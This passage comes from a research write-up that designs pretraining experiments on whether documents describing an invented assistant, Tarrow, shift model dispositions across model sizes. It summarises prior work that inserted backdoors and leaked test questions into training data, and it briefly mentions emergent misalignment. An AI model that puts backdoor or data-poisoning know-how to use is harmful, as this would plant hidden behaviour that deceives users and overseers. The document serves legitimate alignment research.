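
Log-odds are hard to measure when a behaviour is rare. With 1,000 independent prompts in each condition, the 95% margin of error for a one-nat shift is about 0.7 nats if the model initially shows the behaviour 1% of the time, but only 0.2 if it initially shows it 30% of the time. Matching the smaller margin from a 1% start would take about 16 times as many prompts. Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids much of this problem when the behaviour is a single word, but that is difficult for a habit such as pointing out an ambiguous name in a rota.

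### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train models of several sizes from scratch in two arms. One arm would use the same number of Tarrow documents for every model, and the other would keep their share of the corpus fixed. In this example, each document has 1,000 tokens and every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Corpus | Fixed count | Resulting share | Documents needed for a fixed share of 0.025% |
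|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 billion tokens | 5,000 | 0.1% | 1,250 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion tokens | 5,000 | 0.025% | 5,000 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 5,000 | 0.006% | 20,000 |
| 16 billion | 320 billion tokens | 5,000 | 0.0016% | 80,000 |

Each size also needs a model trained without the documents. Because the corpus grows with the model in both arms, a third arm should isolate the effect of model size by training each of the three smaller models with 5,000 documents and the same 20 billion tokens.

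Wei and colleagues provide the closest existing template, because they varied model size and corpus size separately and, for each combination, trained a comparison model without the inserted text. However, they studied memorization rather than conduct, and they did not match tokens per parameter across sizes.

Every model would take the four Tarrow tests, from exact continuation to unfamiliar situations. Some of the documents should appear in many identical copies, since the memorization score might otherwise be close to zero at every size. The testers should also put the description in the prompt to check whether a model can perform the behaviour at all. Using several invented assistants with different habits would let them compare recall and behaviour within a single model size.

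The views described earlier predict different patterns.

| View | Fixed count | Fixed share | Different habits at one model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions behave like recalled facts | Shift rises or falls with fact recall | Shift rises or falls with fact recall | Habits that the model recalls better shift more |
| Dispositions are generalizations | Shift in new situations keeps growing after recall levels off | Same pattern, probably steeper | Recall predicts little once it is high |
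| Dilution dominates | Shift shrinks, even if recall does not | Shift is stable if share is the cause, but shrinks if larger models have firmer priors | Habits the model already expected are easier to strengthen |

The first round of tests should use text completion, since the models will not yet have learned a chat format. All models would then receive identical post-training and take the tests again. If influence grows with size in a way that matters for finished assistants, the larger models should still show larger shifts. If firmer priors dominate, post-training should remove more of the shift from the larger models.

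Research on forgetting gives one reason to match tokens per parameter when comparing models of different sizes. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions partway through the training of models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then continued training on ordinary text. The larger model lost the benefit of seeing the questions more slowly, but stretching the smaller model's forgetting curve by the ratio of the parameter counts made it nearly match the larger model's. In this case, the small model's curve could be used to predict forgetting in the larger one.

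The cost of training, in basic arithmetic operations, is approximately

cost = 6 × parameters × tokens = 120 × parameters²

for 20 tokens per parameter. Each model in the table therefore costs 16 times as much as the one before, and the largest accounts for 94% of a complete series. Repeating the small runs many times is cheap, but most budgets would allow only a few runs at 16 billion parameters. The experimenters should publish their forecast for the largest size, alongside the size-only baseline, before they train it. Even an accurate forecast would leave open what happens above roughly 200 billion parameters, where emergent misalignment seemed to become more consistent.

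### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, save computing time by placing many experiments in the same pretraining run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the data to include ten experiments, among them tests with invented facts, leaked test questions, maths problems and two backdoors. The run took 15 days on one machine with eight processors, so ten separate runs would have taken about 150 days. They compared the model with an existing one that had the same starting parameters and was trained on the same data apart from these changes.

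The ten experiments barely affected general performance. Accuracy on held-back benchmark questions was 55.2%, versus 55.5% for the comparison model. Bordt and Pawelczyk also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, including work on backdoors, which suggests that combining the experiments in one run did not distort their results.

When the run was repeated with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, leaked test questions had more effect in larger models, while one backdoor already worked in the smallest. The maths problems improved reasoning only in the two larger models. The effects of the data changes therefore followed different trends with scale, which is a further reason not to assume that dispositions will follow the same trend as memorization.

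To check whether experiments interfere with each other before a full run, Bordt and Pawelczyk take a partly trained model and continue training it for 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the usual text with data from one experiment. They then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment to build a grid showing whether one experiment's data changes another's result. A final test includes the data from all the experiments at once.

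The method detected interference where the researchers expected it. Training on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The experiments themselves showed no significant interference, including in checks with 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. The method could not assess one memorization experiment, which depended on certain texts being absent throughout training. A 100-step check could also miss interactions that build up slowly.

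Dispositions are a harder case. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may affect each other, and a broad disposition is supposed to appear in situations its documents don't cover. If the documents in one run describe Tarrow as admitting doubt and another assistant as always sounding certain, each set could change how the model plays the other assistant, or an assistant with no name. Tests that use the assistants' names could probably share a run, but testing behaviour in new situations without a name would need a separate run.

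Wei and colleagues used a check that takes more compute but would suit these experiments better. They trained three more 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with only one category of inserted text, and compared them with the model that received all three.
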